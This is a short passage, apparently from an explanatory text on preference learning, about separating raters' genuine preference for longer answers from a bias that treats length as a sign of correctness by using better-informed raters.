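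This method aims to recover human preferences, so even when it works, any human taste for length stays in θ. A researcher could remove part of that taste by using the same equations with different voters. Raters who know which claims are true would replace people in the first equation, and ordinary raters would replace the judge in the second. In the earlier example, θ for length would be 0.2, the taste that remains when raters know the facts, and a would be 0.45, the part that came from treating length as a sign of correctness. A fairly small set of informed votes might then correct a much larger set of ordinary ones, but nobody appears to have tried this with human raters.
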